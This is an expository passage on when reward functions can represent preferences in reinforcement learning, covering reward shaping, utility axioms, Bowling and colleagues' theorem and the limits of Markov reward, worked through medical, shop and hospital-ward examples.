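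Shaping can turn a single reward at the end of the diagnosis into rewards for progress. Suppose the doctor earns the final quality, 0.9, on closing the case, one step after the third visit. With γ = 0.9 this is worth 0.729 × 0.9 = 0.6561 at the start. Let the potential be the current quality of the diagnosis, and zero before the first visit and after the case closes. The bonuses for the three visits are then

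- 0.9 × 0.6 − 0 = 0.54
- 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12
- 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.01

When the doctor closes the case, they earn 0.9 and lose a potential of 0.9, so the net reward for that step is zero. The discounted total is 0.54 + 0.108 + 0.0081 = 0.6561, as before. The third visit improves the diagnosis by 0.1 but earns only 0.01, because waiting for it delays a diagnosis already worth 0.8.

The plain improvements in the first table (0.6, 0.2 and 0.1) don't have this form, and they represent a different purpose. Against a doctor who reaches 0.8 in a single visit and then closes the case, the slow doctor wins by 0.861 to 0.8 on plain improvements but loses by 0.656 to 0.72 on final quality. Plain improvements give credit for a fair diagnosis from the first visit onwards, which makes sense if the patient can start treatment based on it. If treatment can't start until the case closes, the auditor should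 use final quality, with or without the shaping.

Shaping also explains why adding a constant to the reward is sometimes harmless. Giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) produces a bonus of exactly c at every step, so adding a constant is a special case of shaping, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. But if the task can end, the potential must be zero in the final states, which rules out a nonzero constant potential.

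### Notation or measurement

Klassen points out that if each state's potential is its best achievable value, shaping makes the best achievable values all zero, which would make learning easy. For the shop, these potentials are 18 and 22. A little-known shop that coasts earns 1 and stays little known, so its shaped reward is 1 + 0.9 × 18 − 18 = −0.8. The other shaped rewards are calculated the same way.

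| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little known | Coast | 1 | −0.8 |
| Little known | Campaign | 0 | 0 |
| Well known | Coast | 4 | 0 |
| Well known | Campaign | 2 | −0.2 |

Both columns rank every policy the same way. In the original column, coasting with a well-known shop has the largest number. In the shaped column, it ties with campaigning for a little-known shop, even though campaigning there brings in no enquiries. Each shaped number is the loss from taking that action once instead of the best one.

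Abel and Ho take the meaning of a reward function to be a preference over policies, so for them the two columns express the same goal. They compare shaping to rewriting an active sentence in the passive, which changes the form but not the meaning. In their example, a runner wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Unless slowing down also counts against the runner, the best plan is to alternate between slow and fast days.

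On their account, even a whole list of rewards such as 2, −1, 0, 4 has no meaning, and yields no preference over policies, until someone decides how to combine rewards across time and chance. If the rewards are simply added, this list totals 5 and beats the list 3, 1, 0, 0, which totals 4. If they are discounted with γ = 0.5, the first list totals 2 and loses to the second, which totals 3.5.

The shop owner might object that 4 means four dozen enquiries. If so, the original column is true and the shaped one is false, or at least isn't about enquiries. This view is practical because the owner can check the 4 against the telephone log, and an auditor who has to defend a reward function can point to something outside it. Nobody could check the −0.8 without first solving the whole problem. But a perfect planner would act the same with either column, so behaviour alone can't show which one the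 owner had in mind.

A measured quantity also needn't be a degree of satisfaction. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of delivering rocks to a depot, where three tons are better than two but anything under two tons is useless. A delivery of one ton can be measured, but it satisfies the purpose to degree zero. Similarly, a diagnosis might score 0.6 because the doctor identified six of the patient's ten problems, but this doesn't mean it is 60% as good as a complete one.

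Haddawy and Hanks find the degree by asking the person who holds the goal to choose between gambles. In one example, where the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes, they ask what amount, delivered for certain, would be as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing. Someone who answers two tons, and then says that one ton is as good as an even chance of two tons or nothing, values each ton equally. Someone who answers one ton to the first question values the first ton as much as the other three together.

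They also score a goal from a toy world of blocks, in which block B should sit on a red object. Sitting on an object of another colour scores 0.7. If that score came from the same kind of question, it would mean that the person answering considers the partial success as good as a 70% chance of complete success. Numbers obtained this way measure something real about a person's preferences, and a second person could give different numbers for the same tomatoes. This seems the best reading of "degree of satisfaction" when nobody can count the thing that matters. It also fits Abel and Ho's account, since the questions are all about preferences.

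### Diminishing returns and "good enough"

An advertisement usually has less effect the tenth time a customer sees it than the first. Suppose each showing is worth half as much as the one before, so the first is worth 1 and the tenth 1/512. If the state doesn't include how often the customer has seen the advertisement, every showing must get the same reward, and the best plan might be to show it forever to whichever customer is easiest to reach. Adding the number of earlier showings, n, to the state fixes this, because the reward can then be (½)ⁿ.

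With ten customers and counts from 0 to 10, though, there are 11¹⁰ possible states, or about 26 billion. If the customers are all alike, the model only needs to record how many of them are at each count, which cuts the number of states to 184,756.

A "good enough" level often needs much less memory. Haddawy and Hanks consider a goal of delivering 100 tons of tomatoes, where anything beyond that has no value. If the reward each hour is simply the number of tons delivered, a planner will go on delivering after the total reaches 100. They therefore count only the tons that don't take the total over the limit:

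counted tons this hour = min(tons delivered this hour, 100 − tons counted so far)

If 95 tons are already there and 10 more arrive, the reward is 5. The state has to include the running total, but only up to 100 tons, and it doesn't need to include when each load arrived.

The same approach works for any curve u(x) that gives the value of a total x. An action that raises the total from x to y earns u(y) − u(x), so without a discount the rewards for the whole task add up to the value of the final total minus the value of the starting total. For the rocks, u is zero below two tons. If u(x) = x from two tons up, a load that takes the total from 1.5 to 2.5 tons earns 2.5, because it also makes the earlier 1.5 tons useful.

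The value of one achievement can also depend on another. Loading a truck by 7 a.m. may be worth nothing unless the truck also has fuel, and Haddawy and Hanks handle this by treating the two conditions as parts of one goal. *Planning with Goal Utility Dependencies* (Do, Benton and colleagues) later extended planning methods to cases where a goal's value depends on which other goals the agent achieves.

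Diminishing returns are harder to handle when they depend on which things the agent has already done. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone surveying gorilla nests, which gets less information from flying over a place if it has already covered the places around it. A score is submodular if adding an item to a collection helps at least as much as adding it to any larger collection that contains the first. The capped count is another of the paper's examples. If an agent needs d items of some kind, it scores min(number collected, d).

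The state could include the whole set of visited places, but even 20 places give over a million such sets. Prajapat and colleagues instead again reward improvement, training the agent on how much each new place adds to the score given the places already visited. The training program keeps track of the visited places, so the policy can depend on the current place and time alone. However, when chance affects where the drone ends up, a policy that remembered its route could do better.

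They also prove that, under common assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible score in general, even if each action has only one possible outcome. In a restricted setting, where the agent can move to almost any place it chooses, their method guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes a more recent method that replaces such a problem with a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

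People often have a limit of this kind in mind without spelling it out. Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent scorable games in a simulated child's bedroom, and translated 98 of the games into short programs. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. The researchers needed several counting rules to do this. Suppose a player gets a ball into the bin five times, using two different balls:

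| Counting rule | Score | What the state must record |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 5 | Only the throw in progress |
| Once only | 1 | Whether any throw has succeeded |
| Once per object | 2 | Which balls have gone in |

All three games are about getting balls into a bin. Under the first rule a player should keep throwing the easiest ball, under the second a player can stop after one success, and under the third a player should move on to a new ball. To compute the scores, Davidson and colleagues convert each program into a state machine, which tracks the player's progress as it reads the record.

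They left out six games that were unclear or incomplete. They also admit that it isn't obvious how to write a goal like "I want to do well in school" as a program. A student with that goal could list the marks for each subject, but would still have to decide how much a tenth good mark in history adds, and whether it makes up for a bad one in chemistry.

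## The conditions under which one reward function represents a preference

A student may know which of two school reports is better without being able to put a number on the value of a good mark in history. The theory of preferences starts from rankings like this and gives the conditions under which a set of numbers can reproduce them. For a reward function, the items ranked are the sequences of events an agent could go through.

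The preference must rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories, as well as the histories themselves. Suppose a patient prefers a good diagnosis to a fair one, and a fair one to none. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a ranking of this kind doesn't settle whether the middle outcome for certain is better than an even chance of the best or the worst.

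A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ∼ B means that they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

### Four axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A shop owner might compare a year of many enquiries and poor reviews with a year of fewer enquiries and good reviews. The owner may prefer either year or find them equally good, but may not refuse to compare them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish finding two things equally good from having no preference about them at all. Some philosophers think the latter is the right attitude to justice and mercy.

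Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An owner who thinks leaflets are at least as good as posters, and posters at least as good as radio, must think leaflets are at least as good as radio.

Independence is about mixing two lotteries with the same third one. For any p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C

In the X-ray example, the image is unclear with probability 0.1, in which case the doctor prefers referring the patient (A) to sending them home (B). If the image is clear, the doctor makes a diagnosis at once (C). Independence requires the doctor to prefer the plan 0.1A + 0.9C to the plan 0.1B + 0.9C before taking the X-ray. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify this by imagining that chance has already settled which branch will happen but nobody has looked. If the image is clear, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and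 if it is unclear, the doctor still prefers A.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) applies independence only to chance events that the agent doesn't control. If a hospital tosses a coin to choose between two tests, the toss is worth the average of the two tests. A doctor who freely orders each test half the time can still change course, and Pitis argues that this freedom may have extra value. Bowling and colleagues apply independence to all lotteries, including those created by a policy's random choices.

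The last axiom is continuity. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there must be some probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. For example, a patient might find a fair diagnosis as good as a 70% chance of a good one and a 30% chance of none. Haddawy and Hanks relied on break-even points like this when they asked which guaranteed delivery of tomatoes was as good as a gamble. No such point exists if C is so terrible that the patient would accept no risk of it.

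John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a preference relation satisfies these four axioms if and only if it has a utility function u with two properties:

- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B);
- the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its histories, weighted by their probabilities.

The proof constructs u from the break-even points. The best outcome gets a utility of 1, the worst gets 0, and every other outcome gets its break-even probability, so the fair diagnosis gets 0.7. Only the choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, so the utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that one can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, but make no other change. If the worst outcome had a utility of 5 and the best had 25, the fair diagnosis would get 19, which is still 70% of the way from worst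 to best.

### A reward for every history

These four axioms are already enough for a reward of some kind. Bowling and colleagues use the word transition for an observation together with the action that the agent then takes. In an MDP the agent observes the state, so a transition is just a state and an action. Let h·t be the history h followed by the transition t, and define the reward for t as the resulting change in utility:

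r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The rewards along a history add up to the total change in utility, as with the rewards for improving a diagnosis. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show that when a task has a fixed number of steps, some reward on histories expresses the preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms.

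But this reward depends on everything that happened before t. The shop can coast or campaign in either of two states, which gives four transitions and 4¹⁰, or about a million, ten-week histories. The four axioms don't restrict how the utilities of different histories are related, so the owner might have to specify a million separate numbers. Coasting in week ten could be worth 4 after one history and −50 after another that differed only in week two. An agent maximising this reward would have to remember its entire past, and Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory might be unable even to compute the reward. The model of Tschantz, Datta and Wing uses a single number for each state and action, so it needs a further condition on preferences.

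### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues get this condition from the observation that preferences between lotteries can express how much better one thing is than another. Suppose that P is better than Q by γ times as much as A is better than B. In terms of utilities,

u(P) − u(Q) = γ[u(A) − u(B)]

Moving the negative terms across gives

u(P) + γu(B) = u(Q) + γu(A)

The weights on each side are 1 and γ. Dividing by 1 + γ makes them add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities, and each side is then the utility of a lottery. The equation therefore amounts to an indifference between two lotteries, with no utilities in it:

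1/(1+γ) P + γ/(1+γ) B ∼ 1/(1+γ) Q + γ/(1+γ) A

Now let P be the transition t followed by A, written t·A, and let Q be t·B. Putting the same transition in front of A and B should shrink the difference between them by a factor γ(t). This requirement is the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For all lotteries A and B and every transition t,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

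where γ(t) is between 0 and 1.

For example, let A be a good diagnosis worth 12, B a fair one worth 8, and t a week's wait with no reward and a γ of 0.9. On the left, the patient has a 10/19 chance of waiting a week for the good diagnosis, worth 10.8 after the wait, and a 9/19 chance of getting the fair one now, worth 8. On the right, the patient has a 10/19 chance of waiting a week for the fair diagnosis, worth 7.2 after the wait, and a 9/19 chance of getting the good one now, worth 12. Both sides come to 180/19, or about 9.5. If γ were 1, each probability would be a half, and the patient wouldn't mind which diagnosis came late.

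### The theorem

Let ε be the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where the reward r(t) depends only on the transition. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

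which is the usual discounted sum if γ is the same for every transition.

The proof is short in both directions. Given the axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supplies a utility function, and adding a constant makes u(ε) zero. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Then put h for A and ε for B in the fifth axiom and multiply through by 1 + γ(t), which gives

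u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The second term is zero and u(t) is r(t), so this is the formula in the theorem.

For the other direction, suppose the formula holds. Then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) whatever h is, so it is the same for any two histories h₁ and h₂:

u(t·h₁) − γ(t)u(h₁) = u(t·h₂) − γ(t)u(h₂)

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) recovers the fifth axiom. The other four hold because u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

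The theorem also reduces the number of questions someone has to answer. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure that finds the rewards and discounts by asking for break-even points, using only the empty history, each transition alone and each transition repeated. For the shop, that means nine histories instead of a million. If a week of coasting with a well-known shop is worth 4 and two such weeks are worth 7.6, then 7.6 = 4 + 4γ(t), so the discount γ(t) is 0.9. Repeating a transition doesn't reveal its discount if its reward is zero, as it is for a campaign by a little-known shop. The owner would have to value that campaign followed by something else, such as a week of coasting worth 4. The pair would be worth 3.6 if the campaign's discount were also 0.9.

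The reward is unique apart from its scale. Adding a constant to every reward would change the preference, because the lotteries can contain histories of different lengths and longer ones would gain more. Shaping changes it too. A week of coasting with a little-known shop has a reward of 1 before shaping and −0.8 after, so it goes from better than the empty history to worse. Yet both reward functions rank the shop's policies the same way. Two reward functions can therefore represent different preferences over finite histories even though Abel and Ho would count them as expressing the same goal.

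### One discount or many

The theorem usefully allows a different discount after every transition. If the discount for a purpose is 0.9 a week, a transition that takes seven weeks should have a γ(t) of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. When the courier hands over the parcel, γ(t) can be zero, because nothing that happens later affects that purpose.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing assume a single γ, which the five axioms don't guarantee. Anyone who wants a fixed discount has to assume it in the axiom that contains γ(t). Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, replace γ(t) with one number for all transitions. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, adapt the axiom similarly and call the result "Fixed Discount Indifference".

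Economists have long had a related condition called stationarity. It holds when removing a shared first item from two streams of consumption doesn't change their ranking. *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) derives one fixed discount factor from stationarity and several other axioms. Pitis, who had argued in 2019 that a fixed discount can't capture every rational preference, derives a reward and a discount that both depend on the state and action.

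### Memorylessness and additivity

A year before Bowling and colleagues, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had extended the four axioms with a condition that is easier to grasp. They call it memorylessness. If a history h ends in some state, and A and B are lotteries that start from that state, then

h·A ≽ h·B exactly when A ≽ B

A doctor with memoryless preferences can ignore how the patient's case reached its current state when comparing what to do next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that under such preferences, a transition t followed by a future h has utility r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. Putting t before two futures doesn't change their ranking, so the utilities with and without t can differ only by a positive affine transformation, with constant r(t) and scale factor m(t).

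Their other condition, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1. It also lets one past replace another, but now inside a larger lottery. For any two histories h₁ and h₂ that end in the same state,

p(h₁·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1 − p)D

exactly when the same holds with h₂ in place of h₁. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that this is hard to interpret. Roughly, what happened earlier may not change how much is at stake between A and B, compared with what is at stake between C and D. Under memorylessness, the past may change the size of the stakes as long as it doesn't reverse the preference.

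Suppose a patient can have a slow test worth 2, which takes seven weeks, or a quick test worth 1, which takes one week. Either test can lead to a good treatment worth 10 or a fair one worth 8. With a discount of 0.9 a week, the slow test and the good treatment are worth 2 + 0.48 × 10 = 6.8 together, while the quick test and the fair treatment are worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The second plan therefore ranks higher, even though the first has both the better test and the better treatment. Memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference both allow this ranking, but additivity doesn't, because it requires adding the values without a discount, which gives 12 for the first plan and 9 for the second.

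| Condition added to the four axioms | Multiplier on what follows a transition |
|---|---|
| Additivity | 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| Memorylessness | Any number above 0 |

Additivity is therefore the strictest of the three conditions, and the other two overlap, but neither contains the other. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom with γ(t) = 1 is equivalent to additivity. They also state that it is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, but this equivalence fails when γ(t) = 0. Once the parcel has been delivered, every continuation is equally good for the courier's purpose, even though the same continuations might differ in value if the parcel were still in the van. This violates memorylessness as stated in 2022. Shakerinava and colleagues amended the condition in 2025 so that an event may either preserve all preferences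 about what follows or make everything that follows equally good.

Additivity is more compatible with discounting than it looks. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that one can treat the discount as a chance that the process ends at each step, as Murphy does, rather than as part of the preference.

They also describe an even stricter condition, for purposes where only the result matters, not the route, as in chess but not gymnastics. The utility of a history is then the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. One example is rewarding a doctor for improvements in a diagnosis, without a discount.

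### From histories to policies

An owner chooses a policy, and the history that results depends partly on chance. Bowling and colleagues therefore need assumptions about how policies and histories are related. In their account, a goal ranks lotteries over finite histories independently of any particular environment, so the owner must rank even histories that the local market could never produce. The environment only determines which lotteries are available.

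The owner's marketing has no last week, so its history has no final length. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the lottery over its histories is always at least as good. They apply the same rule to running totals of reward. An expensive campaign can be worse than coasting for the first twenty weeks and still be the better policy if it is ahead from then on.

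Because policies matter only through the lotteries they produce, two policies that produce the same lotteries must be equally good. Abel and Ho describe this way of comparing policies as one natural choice among several, and Abel also co-authored the theorem. A different rule for comparing endless histories could change which preferences over policies a reward can express.

The purpose may also belong to someone other than the agent. If the owner hires a program to run the campaigns, the program might observe only clicks on a website while the owner observes sales. In that case, Bowling and colleagues apply the axioms to histories of the owner's observations. The owner calculates the reward, discounts it and sends it to the program, which only has to add up what it receives. With γ = 0.9, the owner sends 4 for a week worth 4 if it comes first and 3.24 if it comes third.

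This makes it easier for a purpose to qualify, because the reward can depend on things the agent never sees. But a correct reward doesn't ensure that the agent can do well. For example, a program that can't see sales could receive a correct reward and still be unable to tell which customers to approach.

### A second opinion

In simple cases, a reward that ignores history can still represent a preference that depends on earlier events, because the discount may vary with the transition. For example, a second medical opinion is usually worth less if the first one was good. Suppose a visit to a specialist is worth 4 by itself. It still adds 4 after a poor first opinion worth 2, but adds only 1 after a good first opinion worth 8. A discount γ(t) of 1 for the poor opinion and ¼ for the good one reproduces these figures.

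But γ(t) multiplies everything that comes afterwards. Suppose the patient could instead have pain relief, which is also worth 4 by itself and is equally useful before or after a good opinion.

| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 |
| Pain relief | 4 |
| Good first opinion | 8 |
| Good first opinion, then specialist | 9 |
| Good first opinion, then pain relief | 12 |

The fourth row requires 9 = 8 + 4γ(t), so γ(t) must be ¼, but the last row requires 12 = 8 + 4γ(t), so γ(t) must be 1. Applying the fifth axiom directly gives the same result. With the specialist as A and pain relief as B, the two sides are worth (9 + 4γ)/(1 + γ) and (12 + 4γ)/(1 + γ), which differ for every γ. The patient is reasonable and satisfies the first four axioms, since the table is itself a utility function, but no reward on single transitions expresses this preference.

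The problem goes away if the state records whether the patient already has a good opinion. A visit to the specialist is then two different transitions, worth 4 for a patient without a good opinion and 1 for a patient with one. Pain relief is worth 4 in both states. With γ(t) = 1 throughout, the last two histories total 8 + 1 = 9 and 8 + 4 = 12, as they should.

This works because the axiom no longer equates a specialist's visit before a good opinion with one after it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh compare only continuations that start from the patient's actual state. Bowling and colleagues' version also requires a utility for impossible histories, such as a good opinion followed by a visit from a patient who still has none on file. The formula assigns this history a utility of 12, which is harmless because no policy could produce it.

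Adding one yes-or-no label at most doubles the number of states. If the value of the specialist's visit depended on exactly what the first doctor said, the state would have to record that as well.

### Whether real purposes meet the conditions

Given these assumptions, a purpose has a reward function if and only if it meets all five axioms. A critic of the reward hypothesis therefore needs only one pair of lotteries that breaks an axiom, and doesn't have to rule out every possible reward function. If the broken axiom is temporal γ-indifference, a defender can reply by including more of the history in the state. This doesn't help with the other four axioms, since they already apply to whole histories.

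A purpose that fails the five axioms cannot be represented by a reward function, but it may still have a best policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that one exists for tasks with a fixed number of steps, assuming completeness, transitivity and a weaker form of independence. Under the weaker form, mixing two lotteries with a third may turn a preference into a tie but may not reverse it. A planner can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, much as in Bellman's method, but comparing lotteries instead of adding numbers.

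The theorem doesn't show that real purposes satisfy the axioms. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the mathematics but argue that the goals of living things often don't satisfy them. They say completeness fails because evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. This argument seems stronger for evolution than for purposes like marketing, where somebody has to choose between campaigns. Their other argument, that an animal keeping its risks within a limit can violate independence, applies more directly to human purposes.

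An older objection is that people are irrational. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments that human choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is different from their behavior in pursuing it. For example, a tired doctor who orders the wrong test may still have a consistent purpose.

That is a reasonable answer when the mistake lies in carrying out the purpose. It is less convincing when the preferences themselves are inconsistent. To find the utility of a fair diagnosis, someone has to ask the patient which gambles would be just as good, and the psychologists studied choices of this kind. If the patient answers 70% when the question mentions the chance of a good diagnosis but 85% when it mentions the chance of getting none, the two answers may not come from a single ranking. A reward function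 could represent a corrected ranking once someone decided which answer to keep, but the theorem doesn't determine which one that should be.

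## Purposes that depend on history or on behaviour as a whole

A hospital manager wants two wards to follow the same infection-control protocol, but doesn't mind which of two equally good protocols they use. This purpose is consistent and easy to state. But a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, scores one choice of protocol at a time, and the manager cares about whether the choices match.

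### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express when the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are already fixed. They let a designer state a task in any of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies;
- an order on policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an order on trajectories, meaning histories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked.

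Each of these can express more than a best policy or a goal. For example, the goal "reach the exit as fast as possible" doesn't specify whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has a higher value from the start state than every policy outside it. The strict version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal values, which the looser version does not. A reward function expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow the designer's order, and an ordering of trajectories if their discounted total rewards do.

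If only one policy is acceptable, the designer can usually give the agent a reward of 1 for each action that follows that policy and 0 for any other action. A larger set of acceptable policies can be impossible to express with a Markov reward. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environment contains a task that no Markov reward expresses. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. Their proof uses a smaller example with two states and two actions, which fits the two wards.

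### Two wards, one protocol

Suppose a doctor works in ward A or ward B each day and chooses protocol 1 or protocol 2. The state is today's ward, and a rota sets tomorrow's ward regardless of the protocol. The four policies are 11, 12, 21 and 22, where the first digit is the protocol used in ward A and the second is the protocol used in ward B.

Let d(A) be the expected discounted number of days in ward A, where a day t steps from now counts as γᵗ. If the doctor alternates, starting in ward A, and γ = 0.9, then d(A) = 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 5.26 and d(B) = 0.9 + 0.729 + … = 4.74. The values of the four policies are

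V(11) = d(A) r(A, 1) + d(B) r(B, 1)

V(22) = d(A) r(A, 2) + d(B) r(B, 2)

V(12) = d(A) r(A, 1) + d(B) r(B, 2)

V(21) = d(A) r(A, 2) + d(B) r(B, 1)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21)

If both matching policies beat both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can make that happen, whatever the rota or the discount factor.

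If the choice of protocol affects which ward comes next, the sums may differ and the argument needs a change. Abel and colleagues show that the task is still impossible. The best policy would have to be a matching one, say 11. One can always get from 22 to the best policy by changing the protocol in one ward at a time, without ever lowering the value. The first change produces a mixed policy, which is therefore at least as good as 22.

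How much this matters depends on why the manager wants the wards to match. The reason may be that nurses move between wards and make mistakes when the protocols differ. The chance of a mistake in ward B then depends on the protocol in ward A, so the state must record that protocol for the transition probabilities to be right. Once it does, a penalty for mistakes is enough. The counterexample applies if the manager values consistency for its own sake, or for some benefit that the model leaves out, such as easier inspections.

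### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward function or shows that there isn't one. For each policy, it computes the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, as with d(A) and d(B) above. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard linear programming software can solve many such inequalities at once.

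The program looks for the rewards that give the largest margin, ε, between the acceptable policies and the rest. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the program has found a suitable reward function. For the wards, two of the requirements are V(11) ≥ V(12) + ε and V(22) ≥ V(21) + ε. Adding them and using the equation above gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be above zero, and the program reports that no suitable reward function exists.

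The algorithm only has to make the acceptable policies beat their neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It can skip all other comparisons because one can improve a policy by changing its action in one state at a time. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but two acceptable policies have at most 16 neighbours between them. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description, but that description can be very long. A full order on the policies for ten states and three actions would have to rank 59,049 of them.

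Abel and colleagues tested how often tasks are expressible by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, usually with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. They tested 200 sets for each setting and varied six features, including the number of states and the number of acceptable policies. The share of expressible sets was below 100% in nearly every setting, and it fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies within a set became less alike. More sets were expressible under the looser standard, which allows acceptable policies to differ in value.

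The four policies for the two wards form 15 non-empty sets. Under the strict standard, a reward function can express nine of them, because the protocols that are best in ward A can't depend on the choice in ward B. Under the looser standard, it can express 13, all except "the wards must match" and "the wards must differ".

Abel and colleagues take their results as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived special cases. This holds for sets of policies, but people don't choose their purposes by drawing policies at random. Someone who accepts two very different policies usually has a reason that covers both, and that reason may reveal something missing from the state, as with the nurses' mistakes.

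The method can produce a useful reward when a suitable one exists. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid containing a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire made only moves that couldn't end in it, and relied on slips to make progress. A learning program given the designed reward quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

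### States the agent never reaches

In the other type of counterexample, a doctor never leaves ward A. Suppose the manager accepts only policy 21, which uses protocol 2 in ward A and would use protocol 1 in ward B. Policy 22, which would use protocol 2 in both wards, produces the same histories, so the two policies have equal values under every reward function.

Bowling and colleagues trace the two types of counterexample to the failure of different assumptions. A preference between 21 and 22 violates their assumption that policies are equally good if they produce the same lotteries over histories. The manager's preferences in the matching wards violate temporal γ-indifference, which lets an earlier event shrink the difference between two futures but not reverse it. After a day of protocol 1 in ward A, the manager prefers protocol 1 in ward B, but after a day of protocol 2 in ward A, the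 manager prefers protocol 2 in ward B.

The doctor who never leaves ward A seems the less serious problem. A manager who cares what the doctor would do in ward B probably thinks the doctor might end up there. If the rota gives even a one-in-a-million chance of that, a reward for using protocol 1 in ward B makes 21 strictly better than 22. A learning program would hardly ever see that reward, but a planner could take it into account. The matching wards are harder to deal with because the doctor regularly works in both.

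### Enlarging the state

The main reply to the matching example is to put the missing information into the state, as with the second medical opinion. The state gains a label that records which protocol the doctor used on the first day, or "none yet". The reward is −1 on any day when the doctor's protocol differs from the recorded one, and 0 otherwise. Policies 11 and 22 now have a value of 0. On the alternating rota, 12 and 21 lose 1 on every day in ward B, for a value of −4.74. The earlier proof no longer works because the reward for using protocol 1 in ward B now depends on the label.

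This turns two states into at most six. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the matching type of counterexample by constructing a new state in this way. The 2021 paper anticipated this reply but deliberately kept the states fixed. It also warned that rewards on whole histories are hard to learn from because the number of histories grows so quickly.

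In principle, the remedy works for any preference that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since the state can be the entire history. But it is practical for the wards only because one label with three values contains everything the manager cares about.

Planning researchers have used such summaries for some time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) labels each state with enough of the past to determine the immediate reward. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) combines the environment with an automaton that tracks the reward. The result is an ordinary MDP, so all the usual methods apply.

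The remedy makes the reward hypothesis a weaker claim. If a designer can add anything to the state, saying that a reward function can express a purpose adds little to saying that the purpose satisfies the four axioms. The claim is more informative when the state is small or when someone else has already chosen it.

### Reward machines

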